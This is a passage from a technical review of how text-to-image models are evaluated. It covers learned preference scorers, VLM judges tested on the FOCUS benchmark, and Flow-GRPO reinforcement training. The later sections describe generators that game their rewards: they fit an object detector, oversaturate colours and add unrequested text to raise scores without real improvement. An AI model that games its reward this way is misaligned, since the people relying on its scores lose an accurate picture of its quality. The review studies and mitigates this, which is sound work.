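| UnifiedReward | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 |
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, choosing directly | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, choosing directly | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing directly | 74.4 |

ImageReward and HPSv2 score close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they are nearly useless here. These figures are lower than they would be on ordinary images, because Hu and colleagues first removed pairs on which nine VLM judges almost all agreed. That filter doesn't explain why the learned scorers trail the best VLMs, because none of the scorers were among the nine judges, but some of the benchmarked VLMs were and so lost their easiest pairs.

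Hu and colleagues call it plausible that some scorers do badly because they were trained on images from older generators. PickScore's result is evidence against this explanation. PickScore uses CLIP and was trained in 2023 on Stable Diffusion images, yet it is only 1.6 points behind HPSv3, which had newer images and a much larger backbone. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

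Hu and colleagues also credit preference training with raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 9.4 points, from 50.4% to UnifiedReward's 59.8%. But VQAScore reaches 58.3% with the same model and no preference training, by scoring images on the model's probability of answering "yes". Most of the 9.4 points may therefore reflect how bad the original model is at choosing between two images directly.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a scorer fits its own dataset. It tested HPSv3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on two benchmarks. HPSv3 scored higher than Gemini on HPD v3, its own dataset (74.0% to 65.6%), but lower on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (59.4% to 70.8%).

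The swing is a measured bias towards the training data, but its source is uncertain. HPSv3 may have learned the look of certain generators, the taste of its annotators, or the kinds of prompts they saw. The two sets of annotators also had different instructions. Multimodal RewardBench 2 puts more emphasis on prompt details, such as spatial relations and written text, so a scorer that has learned to score attractive pictures highly would do worse on it even if the generators were the same.

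### Bright colours and unrequested people

Researchers often suspect that these scorers give higher scores to particular styles. Kao and colleagues describe a tendency towards bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and people. In their main example, the prompt was for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added a person to the scene, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Ma and colleagues saw overly saturated colours when they used PickScore to select images over several rounds of redrawing.

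These examples show that such images can score well, but not how often a scorer ranks them above images that people prefer. People may also like bright colours, in which case the high scores are correct predictions. Measuring the bias would require pairs of images that people find equally good and that differ only in colour or lighting. In both cases, the critics were also presenting a competing scorer.

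Kirstain and colleagues, who built PickScore, looked at examples where it disagreed with CLIP. They noticed that PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, and that this image was sometimes less faithful to the prompt, but they didn't count the cases.

### Why people still use them

Learned scorers are good at choosing an image that people will like. Kirstain and colleagues generated many versions of an image, using different random seeds and slightly altered prompts, and had several scorers each choose one. People preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons and to an ordinary image from the same generator in 71.4%. Xu and colleagues got similar results when ImageReward selected from 9, 25 or 64 images. Its choices beat random ones 77.1% of the time.

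PickScore predicted the web-app users' choices correctly 70.5% of the time, and human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, did so 68.0% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman. The test had 500 examples, so the difference could be chance, and the experts didn't know what the users had in mind. It is still impressive that a CLIP model predicts strangers' choices about as well as other people do.

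A checklist can't make many of these predictions. If two images both show a red bicycle by a lake, a checklist may give both full marks, even if one has a bent frame and muddy colours. Results from Kao and colleagues give a rough measure of this loss. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write general rules that explained people's choices in 256 pairs, then kept and weighted the most predictive rules. With Qwen3-VL-8B checking the rules, this learned checklist predicted 63.9% of the choices in HPD v3, about ten points fewer than HPSv3. Part of that gap comes from the model checking the rules, because the same method reached 70.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the checklist with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.5%, ahead of HPSv3 at 59.4%.

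Learned scorers also rarely produce ties. By contrast, when Kao and colleagues had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B score each image separately without learned rules, it gave both images the same score in about 63% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. A scorer that ties this often is of little use for picking the best of several images.

The older scorers also need little compute. PickScore takes one pass through CLIP's two encoders, with no questions to write or answer, and Kirstain and colleagues trained it in less than an hour on eight GPUs. HPSv3 loses much of this advantage because it runs a 7-billion-parameter model for every image. VQAScore on a similar VLM needs about the same compute and is the better choice for judging only whether an image matches its prompt.

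## Large general-purpose models as judges: the FOCUS test

Learned scorers need training on many thousands of human choices. A large general-purpose VLM can judge images without this training, given written instructions. It receives the prompt, the image and a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns scores with its reasons. Benchmarks built on such judges include WISE, which tests world knowledge; TIIF-Bench, which tests complex instructions; and OneIG-Bench, which also covers text within images and style.

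### A rubric in use

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, compared four commercial generators on 48 difficult prompts. GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a rubric for each image, and Gemini 3.1 Pro applied it. One prompt asks for a car-shaped mailbox with four tires and a sign that reads "1118 PRINTERY RD." For FLUX.2's image, the rubric has eight requirements worth 54 points in total and six possible defects that cost 3 to 6 points each. Gemini decided that the mailbox didn't look like a car, which lost 10 points, and found three defects worth 17 points:

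score = (44 − 17) / 54 = 50%

Gemini also gave a one-sentence reason for every verdict, which makes some of its mistakes easy to find. For example, it awarded 10 points because the sign had exactly the right text, then took off 6 because the letters were garbled. Without that deduction, the image would have scored 61%.

### Scoring, choosing and comparing with a reference

A judge can score one image at a time, choose the better of two, or compare an image with a reference image that people have accepted as good. Scoring single images is the most common method. References are often unavailable, because most prompts have no agreed correct picture.

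A model can look far more accurate when it chooses between two images than when it scores each one separately, simply because choosing produces fewer ties. When Kao and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B both images from each pair in Multimodal RewardBench 2, it picked the right one 59.4% of the time. When it scored the images separately, it gave the right one the higher score in only 26.5% of pairs, mostly because it often gave both the same score. Breaking those ties at random would have raised the figure to 58%, so seeing the images together hardly improved its judgment.

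### How FOCUS works

In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues tested all three methods with a benchmark called FOCUS. They took 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks and generated a good image for each with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for adding one particular error to each image, and Gemini 3 Pro Image made the edit.

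Annotators compared each edited image with the original. They kept an edit as an error if it was subtle but should clearly lower the score, and discarded edits that were too obvious. They put edits that should not affect the score into a separate group. This left 1,844 images with errors and 519 with harmless changes.

What counts as a missed error depends on the method:

- **Scoring:** the edited image gets the same score as the original.
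- **Choosing:** the judge doesn't pick the original as the only winner. It sees each pair in both orders.
- **Reference:** the edited image gets a perfect score when the judge compares it with the original.

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. Khan and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some versions added a general rubric or set of rules, some asked for separate scores on aspects such as accuracy and completeness, and some did both. When a judge scored aspects separately, an error counted as missed only if none of the relevant scores changed.

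### How many errors the judges missed

The table gives the percentage of errors that each judge missed:

| Method and instructions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, plain | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Scoring, rubric | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Scoring, separate aspects | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| Scoring, aspects and rubric | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
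| Choosing, plain | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Choosing, rules | 33.8 | 32.0 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
| Choosing, separate aspects | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Choosing, aspects and rules | 18.0 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

With plain instructions, three of the four judges missed more than half of the errors when scoring one image at a time. These miss rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary errors, because the annotators discarded the obvious ones. The annotators also saw both images and a description of the error, so their labels don't show how many errors a person would miss when scoring a single image.

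Gemini missed the fewest errors in eight of the nine rows. It also wrote the instructions for the edits, so it may have had an advantage in finding the kinds of errors it would generate.

Physically implausible images, such as one with shadows pointing towards the light, were the hardest for the judges, both when scoring and when choosing. Clashes within a scene, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon, were the easiest. The judges may have struggled with physical implausibility because VLMs tend to report what they expect to see. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), several VLMs were always right about unaltered pictures but averaged only 17% accuracy on pictures changed to contradict what people normally see.

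Errors in written text were particularly hard to detect with a reference image. *WeGenBench* warns that VLM judges often accept misspelt text, so it also uses a dedicated text reader.

### Harmless edits also change the verdict

Khan and colleagues conclude that choosing is the most reliable method and that asking about separate aspects helps. Their results for harmless edits cast doubt on both conclusions. The next table is calculated from their figures and averages the four judges. It gives the percentage of edits that changed the verdict, which for the reference method means that the image got less than a perfect score:

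| Method and instructions | Edits with an error | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, plain | 48 | 38 |
| Scoring, separate aspects | 61 | 51 |
| Choosing, plain | 67 | 72 |
| Choosing, separate aspects | 77 | 86 |
| Reference | 73 | 66 |

With plain instructions, errors changed the judges' scores only about ten percentage points more often than harmless edits did. Asking the judges to score separate aspects raised both rates by 13 points, so the difference stayed the same. Khan and colleagues count any change in the score as a detection, even if it has nothing to do with the error. The judges probably caught more errors when scoring separate aspects mainly because several scores have more chances to change than one.

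If Khan and colleagues counted both kinds of edits the same way, the judges chose the original over a harmless edit even more often than over an edit with an error. They may be biased toward unedited images, perhaps because editing leaves visible traces. The harmless edits aren't a perfect control, since some may have made the picture slightly worse without contradicting the prompt. A better test would include edits that repair an error, so that the original is the wrong choice.

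The measure for the reference method has a similar weakness. When Khan and colleagues used a different correct image as the reference instead of the original, Gemini's rate of missed errors fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. They suggest that judges benefit from a more varied reference. But they asked the judges how closely the image matches the reference, so even a flawless image should get a perfect score less often when the reference looks different.

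### Reasons and reasoning

Judges sometimes mention an error in their explanations but leave the score unchanged. Khan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of an error. Counting these mentions as detections reduced the number of missed errors only slightly, though more for scoring than for choosing. The judge therefore seems never to have detected most of the errors it missed.

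An unchanged score can be consistent with the judge's reasons. In one of the rubrics, a 4 out of 5 allows minor issues. Suppose the original image gets a 4 because of a clumsy hand, and the edited version also has a sign that reads "COEFEE". A judge could mention the spelling and still reasonably give a 4.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. When judges scored separate aspects with a rubric, the medium reasoning setting worked best, and the highest setting missed more errors than medium did. When they chose between images, more reasoning generally made them less accurate. Since the main tests used the highest setting, less reasoning might have lowered some of the failure rates in the table. Khan and colleagues couldn't see the models' reasoning, so the cause is unknown.

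### Newer judges

All four models have successors, which could have lower failure rates on FOCUS. The closest newer test is about image editing. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, on 1,196 edited images. They measured how much the ratings changed when they added irrelevant details.

Each judge also rated the same images twice. GPT-5.5's ratings of how well the images followed the instruction changed by about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, and Gemini 3.5's by about 1.4. The ratings from Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 changed by only about 0.2. If the judges in FOCUS were similarly unstable, that could explain part of the effect of harmless edits.

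A false claim that most other evaluators liked an edit raised the ratings given by all five judges. A small sticker on the image changed GPT-5.5's rating for preserved detail by almost two points, though a judge has good reason to object to a sticker that nobody requested. Image order caused the most serious problem. Swapping the images reversed up to 60.9% of choices, while repeating the question with the order unchanged reversed between 1.0% and 10.5%.

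A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees two images. To deal with this, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the judge compare every pair in both orders and combines the verdicts. *Draw and Tell* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and puts each image on a random side. It judges each pair in a fresh session, and the judge doesn't know which generator made which image. Random placement prevents order from favouring one generator on average, but individual verdicts may still depend on it.

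### Do judges favour their own family?

Abdoli and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the images, and another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, ranked first with 84.8 points to FLUX.2's 82.3. They acknowledge that the scorer may favour a generator from its own family, and they didn't check its scores against people's. Gemini's generator may really be better, so the ranking isn't evidence of favouritism. The 2.5-point lead could also be chance, since the gap varied widely between prompts. Gemini's generator beat FLUX.2 by 50 points on the mailbox prompt and lost by 42 on a prompt about a swimming competition.

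The best evidence of favouritism in VLM judges comes from a study of captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs each describe 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for comparison and once without, giving 1.296 million scores.

The Philautia-Eval method tries to separate a model's favouritism towards its own captions from the quality of those captions. If a model's captions are really better, other judges should also score them higher. The method first puts all judges on the same scale, to correct for strict and lenient ones. It then measures how many standard deviations a model's score for its own captions lies above the average score the 12 judges gave them.

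All 12 models scored their own captions above the average, whether or not the human captions were included. If each model were equally likely to score itself above or below the average, all 12 would score themselves above it about once in 4,000 times. The highest value was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. The maximum with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL's score for its own captions was an extreme outlier. But the value doesn't show how many points InternVL added to its own score. If 11 judges all gave exactly 0.70, the twelfth would reach the maximum by giving either 0.71 or 0.95.

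Results are mixed on whether text judges favour their own answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, some weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them.

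Philautia-Eval measures favouritism in how models judge captions. There may be no published equivalent for generated images, where favouritism could also work differently. Koyama and colleagues suspect that a model favours its own captions because it assigns their wording a high probability. That explanation wouldn't apply to a VLM judging an image it didn't generate, though the VLM could still favour a generator trained on similar data.

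The indirect evidence so far doesn't suggest that judges strongly favour images from their own model family. Kamath and colleagues' human labels gave no sign that Qwen3-VL favours Qwen-Image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, GPT models were not much better at counting in images generated by GPT-4o, although that tests whether a model reads an image correctly, not whether it scores the image too generously.

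### Generators and judges from one laboratory

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Alibaba, which has an obvious conflict of interest because it also develops the Qwen-Image generators that the benchmark ranks. The benchmark's judge, Q-Judger, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 art-school graduates, who didn't know which generator had made each image. Q-Judger rates each image as fail, pass or excellent (0, 60 or 100 points) on up to 56 aspects, and the benchmark averages these scores in stages.

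With Chinese prompts, Q-Judger ranks OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first among 18 generators, with 64.7 points. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, from the same laboratory as Q-Judger, is fifth with 57.8, and two older Qwen generators are twelfth and sixteenth. The correlation between Q-Judger's ranking and that of human experts is 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English prompts.

That correlation doesn't rule out favouritism towards one generator. If Q-Judger ranked a single generator eight places too high and kept the others in the experts' order, the correlation would still be 0.93. Checking for bias requires comparing the Qwen generators' places in the two rankings. The correlation is also weak evidence of how well Q-Judger scores single images, which matters because Li and colleagues recommend Q-Judger for improving generators as well as ranking them.

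Using another company's model avoids the conflict of interest but can introduce that model's biases. Li and colleagues criticise the UniGenBench++ benchmark for training its judge on labels from Gemini 2.5, because the judge learns Gemini's mistakes and preferences. They trained their own judge on human labels and released it publicly, so others can test it for bias.

### Closed judges

Closed models such as GPT-5.4 run only on their developers' servers. If the developer changes the model, scores from before and after may not be comparable. If the developer withdraws it, nobody can add a new generator to the old leaderboard without rescoring all the images with a different judge. Even without changes, a closed judge's scores may be hard to reproduce, as the repeated ratings from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 show.

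*Blending Concepts* chose the open model Qwen3.5-27B partly for this reason, with little loss of accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about 200 images, Qwen's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class of answer) against human answers was 80.2%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.4. The two judges' rankings of 11 generators correlated at 0.99 on these questions and 0.94 on ratings from 1 to 5.

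Open judges don't always come this close to proprietary ones. On FOCUS, Qwen3.5-397B missed 25.9% of errors when choosing with separate aspects, compared with 17.7% for Gemini, and Qwen3-VL-32B also trailed Gemini 3 Pro on Multimodal RewardBench 2. One compromise is to use both kinds of judge. *Draw and Tell* uses Claude Opus 5.5 for its main results but repeats its fine-detail studies with Qwen3-VL-32B, so other researchers can rerun at least those studies with the same judge.

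## Flow-GRPO: training a generator on its judge's score

A judge's scores can also be used to train a generator through reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, the judge scores them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) used GenEval's own checker as the judge and raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. A higher score after such training may mean that the generator has improved, but it may also mean that the generator has adapted to the wording of the test or to the judge's mistakes.

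### How the training works

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium turns random noise into an image in a series of denoising steps. Normally the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step, which makes the images more varied and gives each step a probability that training can raise or lower. Training uses 10 steps per image instead of the usual 40. The images look rougher, but the method only needs to compare them with each other.

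Training repeats these steps for many prompts:

1. The generator makes a group of 24 images for one prompt.
2. The checker gives each image a reward.
3. A formula turns each reward into an advantage, which is positive for images above the group average and negative for those below it.
4. Training makes the denoising steps behind the above-average images more likely and the others less likely.

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

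Flow-GRPO penalizes the generator for moving far from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and original models, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight (0.04 for the GenEval reward). At each denoising step, the KL divergence grows with the squared difference between the two models' predictions.

GenEval itself only passes or fails an image, but the reward gives partial credit. For counting prompts,

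reward = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

When a prompt specifies a colour or position, an image gets part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is right too.

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the group has only five images. In image C, one giraffe stands partly behind another and the detector misses it.

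| Image | Giraffes in the image | Giraffes detected | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +1.07 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +1.07 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −1.60 |

The average reward is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.187. Training makes images like A and B more likely, and makes C and D less likely by the same amount as each other, although C is correct. After many such groups, the generator should draw four giraffes more often, but also learn to keep them apart so that the detector can count them.

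The generator learns nothing from a group whose images all get the same reward. Similarly, Zhang and Liu point out that if no image in a group has the cup to the left of the umbrella, the generator can still use the partial credit to learn to draw both objects, but not how to arrange them. It has to learn the arrangement from groups for other prompts.

### From 0.63 to 0.95

Liu and colleagues gave the weakest categories the most training prompts, and these improved the most:

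| Category | Share of training prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Two coloured objects | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Colour | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GenEval's scripts generated the training prompts. Liu and colleagues removed all the test prompts from them, including versions that name the same objects in a different order. Zhang and Liu confirm that none of the 553 test prompts is among the 33,199 distinct training prompts. The generator can't have memorised the test prompts, but it was trained on prompts from the same templates and scored by the same checker as in the test.

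The training reward also penalises extra objects, which the benchmark often accepts. Zhang and Liu's stricter rule lowered the original generator's score by 13 points, but it lowered the trained generator's score only from 0.94 to 0.91. The trained generator rarely adds extra objects, an improvement that the official score mostly doesn't reflect.

### The evidence for little reward hacking

Reward hacking is a rise in the training score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues looked mainly for losses in image quality and variety. They generated images for DrawBench's prompts and graded them with five automatic scorers, including DeQA, which detects distortions and damaged textures:

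| Scorer | Original | Trained with the penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Both trained versions scored 0.95 on GenEval, even though one had become much worse at making pictures. With the penalty, the other scores hardly fell, and some rose. Liu and colleagues concluded that very little reward hacking had occurred.

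That conclusion rests on automatic scorers, and another of their experiments shows that such scorers can miss a loss of variety. When they trained the generator on PickScore without the penalty, its images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. All five scores in the table still rose, with DeQA going from 4.07 to 4.16 and UnifiedReward from 3.33 to 3.57. A scorer that grades one image at a time can't detect that all the images look alike.

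### Better images

The strongest evidence that Flow-GRPO taught the generator something useful is its improvement on prompts that specify positions. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each test prompt. The original generator never succeeded on 31 of the 100 position prompts. On those same prompts, the trained generator succeeded 93% of the time.

Most of this gain must have come from the generator learning to place objects differently, not from the objects becoming easier to detect. For those 31 prompts, Zhang and Liu also compared only the images in which the checker had found both objects. The original generator had arranged them as requested in 5% of these images, and the trained generator in 98%.

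The original generator could already solve nearly every prompt about single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours within 32 attempts. In these categories, training mostly made it succeed more often on prompts it could already solve.

The gains also carry over to objects and numbers of objects that the generator wasn't trained on. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised the score on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. In their own training runs, Zhang and Liu found that generators began to solve previously unsolved position prompts first for objects they had trained on, and more slowly for new ones.

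The improvement was smaller on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ from GenEval's. The position score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the counting score from 0.593 to 0.675, but the texture score fell slightly. Like GenEval, T2I-CompBench++ uses detectors to check positions and counts, so it isn't a fully independent test.

### Familiarity with the templates

Part of a gain on GenEval may come from the generator adapting to the benchmark's short, formulaic prompts. Wording alone can change the score, as the rewritten prompts in the GenEval audit showed. In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite prompts, which raised Flux.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.79 without changing the generator.

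*Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenEval++, a harder test with 280 prompts. Most add one or two objects or attributes to a GenEval-style prompt. GPT-4.1 checks each image against a checklist and passes it only if every item is right.

| Generator | GenEval | GenEval++ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.74 | 0.296 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 0.246 |
| Bagel | 0.82 | 0.371 |
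| BLIP3-o 8B | 0.84 | 0.307 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.739 |
| Echo-4o | 0.89 | 0.679 |

Janus-Pro beats Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by 6 points on GenEval, and BLIP3-o beats it by 10. On GenEval++, Janus-Pro is 5 points behind Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and BLIP3-o is 1 point ahead, a difference of three images. BLIP3-o also matches GPT-4o on GenEval but scores less than half as high on GenEval++. These results are consistent with some generators owing part of their GenEval scores to familiarity with its templates.

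But the two tests also differ in difficulty, judge and the skills they require. Four of the seven prompt types in GenEval++ involve counting, and BLIP3-o counts badly. It beats Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by 0.600 to 0.350 on prompts that combine colours and positions, but loses by 0.250 to 0.500 on plain counting. Weak counting could explain why it lost its lead, even if templates played no part.

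Janus-Pro's results are harder to explain this way. On GenEval's position prompts, it scores 0.79 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scores 0.33, but on GenEval++'s prompts with colours and positions, Janus-Pro scores 0.300 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scores 0.350. The GenEval++ comparison uses only 40 prompts, though, and Janus-Pro is well ahead on prompts that combine positions and sizes. Familiarity with templates is a plausible reason for some of the drop, but isolating its effect would require testing the same skills with new wording and the same judge.

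Echo-4o's own high score raises the same question. Ye and colleagues made Echo-4o by training Bagel on about 179,000 images from GPT-4o. For 68,000 of these, they built the prompts from templates that combine colours, positions, counts and sizes, which GenEval++ also tests. The GenEval++ judge comes from the same company as GPT-4o, so a shared bias towards GPT-4o's visual style could also raise Echo-4o's score.

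### Images that are easier to check

The error rates that fit the GenEval audit have the judge passing about 85% of correct images (T) and 15% of wrong ones (F). At those rates, the generator would score only about 0.85 even if every image were correct, so better images alone could not have raised its score to 0.95. They account for at most 22 of the 32 points it gained, and the other 10 would have to come from a change in the error rates.

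How the error rates must have changed depends on how many of the new images are correct:

- If people would accept every image, T must have risen to 0.95.
- If they would accept 95%, and F is still 0.15, T must be about 0.99.
- If they would accept 90%, the checker must also pass at least half of the wrong images, even if it passes every correct one.

The most likely explanation is that training moved the generator towards pictures that suit the detector, with whole objects, clear gaps between them and plain colours. This is an inference, because the audit didn't include Flow-GRPO's images. The 85% figure is also an estimate based on other generators. If the checker passed 90% of correct images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the unexplained part would shrink to 5 points. But the trained generator solves more of the difficult prompts, which should normally lower T.

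Human labels support the inference. Bhatnagar's detector-based judge rejected more of the correct images from the original generator than from its Flow-GRPO version. *UniEvo-VL* adds that a generator trained without the GenEval score can get better at following prompts and still not reach a nearly perfect score.

The purple toy bear, which GenEval's detector counts as a teddy bear, shows how a generator can fit its judge. Flow-GRPO with the penalty still draws the toy. Zhang and Liu found that a version trained without the penalty draws the kind of animal the detector recognizes as a bear, always in the same pale style. This raises the score, but the image is no better for someone who was happy with a purple toy bear.

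Pictures that are easy for a detector to check aren't necessarily worse, since most people who ask for four giraffes probably want to see all four. But the generator may become less likely to draw a herd in which the animals overlap.

### Training on other scorers

GenEval's checker has fixed rules, but a generator can also learn to fit scorers that were themselves trained. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro separately on four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge prompt matching, and a mixture of HPS and the detector. They tracked eight scores during training.

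Each version mainly improved on the reward it was trained on and on similar scorers. Training on the detector or the VLM lowered the scores for human preference and image quality. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the matching scores from the detector and the VLM. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently with any reward. Training on the mixture of rewards gave steadier but more moderate gains.

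In line with these results, the HPS version produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the versions trained on prompt-matching rewards produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. With all four rewards, Hong and colleagues also found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body merged with a bear's head.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports a similar result for PickScore. After Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium beat its original version in 79.3% of comparisons according to PickScore and 65.9% according to HPSv2.1. It won only 49.2% according to VQAScore, and its GenEval score rose only from 67.0 to 67.5. The training probably made the images more attractive, but there is no sign that they matched their prompts better.

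A fall on another scorer isn't proof of reward hacking, since that scorer has biases too. HPS might lower its score for a plain background even if the image is exactly what the prompt asked for. Visible defects are better evidence, so Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers notice them. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with a visible defect and one without. Ties count as half:

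| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance, although it is meant to predict which image people prefer. The detector gave both images the same score in most pairs, which is reasonable for a judge that only checks whether the objects are there. But when that score is used as a reward, the generator isn't penalised for drawing a bent racket if the detector still recognises it.

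Hong and colleagues added their own scorer, ArtifactReward, which asks the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image has unrealistic defects and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They improved the question's wording with an automatic procedure that used about 200 labelled images. The 80% is partly because ArtifactReward is the only scorer in the table made for this task, and any overlap between the labelled images and the test pairs would inflate that figure.

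The ArtifactReward score didn't rise meaningfully during training on the other rewards, so training failed to remove the defects, though it may not have caused them. Results on WISE, where GPT-4o is the judge, are also mixed. With the smaller Janus-Pro, training on every reward improved realism, including HPS (from 0.355 to 0.452). The larger Janus-Pro is the clearer case of reward hacking, because training it on HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 while the aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653.

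### Remedies

The KL penalty is the simplest remedy in Flow-GRPO, and the DeQA scores show that it matters. Another remedy is to stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this avoids the collapse without addressing its cause. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty does more than early stopping. With a suitable weight, training reached the same high reward as without the penalty and preserved image quality, though it took longer.

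Other remedies change the reward. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the scorer so that small changes to the image or the scorer's weights affect the score less. This should make it harder for a generator to raise its score through tiny, meaningless details. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* has a VLM compare the images in a group two at a time, with each pair shown in both orders, and rewards each image according to its wins and losses. This method beat the alternatives on most scorers, but those scorers are also automatic.

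Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism score on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582. Its overall score rose from 0.451 to 0.488, above the untrained model's 0.469. Kao and colleagues instead used their learned checklist as the Flow-GRPO reward and report better results on TIIF-Bench and UniGenBench++ than with single-number scorers.

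The best evidence for a remedy comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, because people judged the results. It uses DiffusionNFT instead of Flow-GRPO, but this method also favours images that score above their group's average. Researchers at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on blind votes, trained FLUX.2-dev on several rewards together, including a preference scorer trained on about 5 million votes, a checklist of what the prompt requests, similar to DSG, and a penalty for unrequested additions when the prompt calls for strict adherence.

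After a first round of training, the researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring tricks. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it made photorealistic images for prompts that asked for an illustration. In a second round, a VLM checked for both, and an image with either one lost any positive preference reward. Images without them got no bonus, so the generator couldn't earn points just by satisfying the VLM.

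The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's image to the original's, on 1,000 prompts:

| Reward | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% |
| Also penalising unrequested additions | 64.2% |
| Also removing the reward for known tricks | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% |

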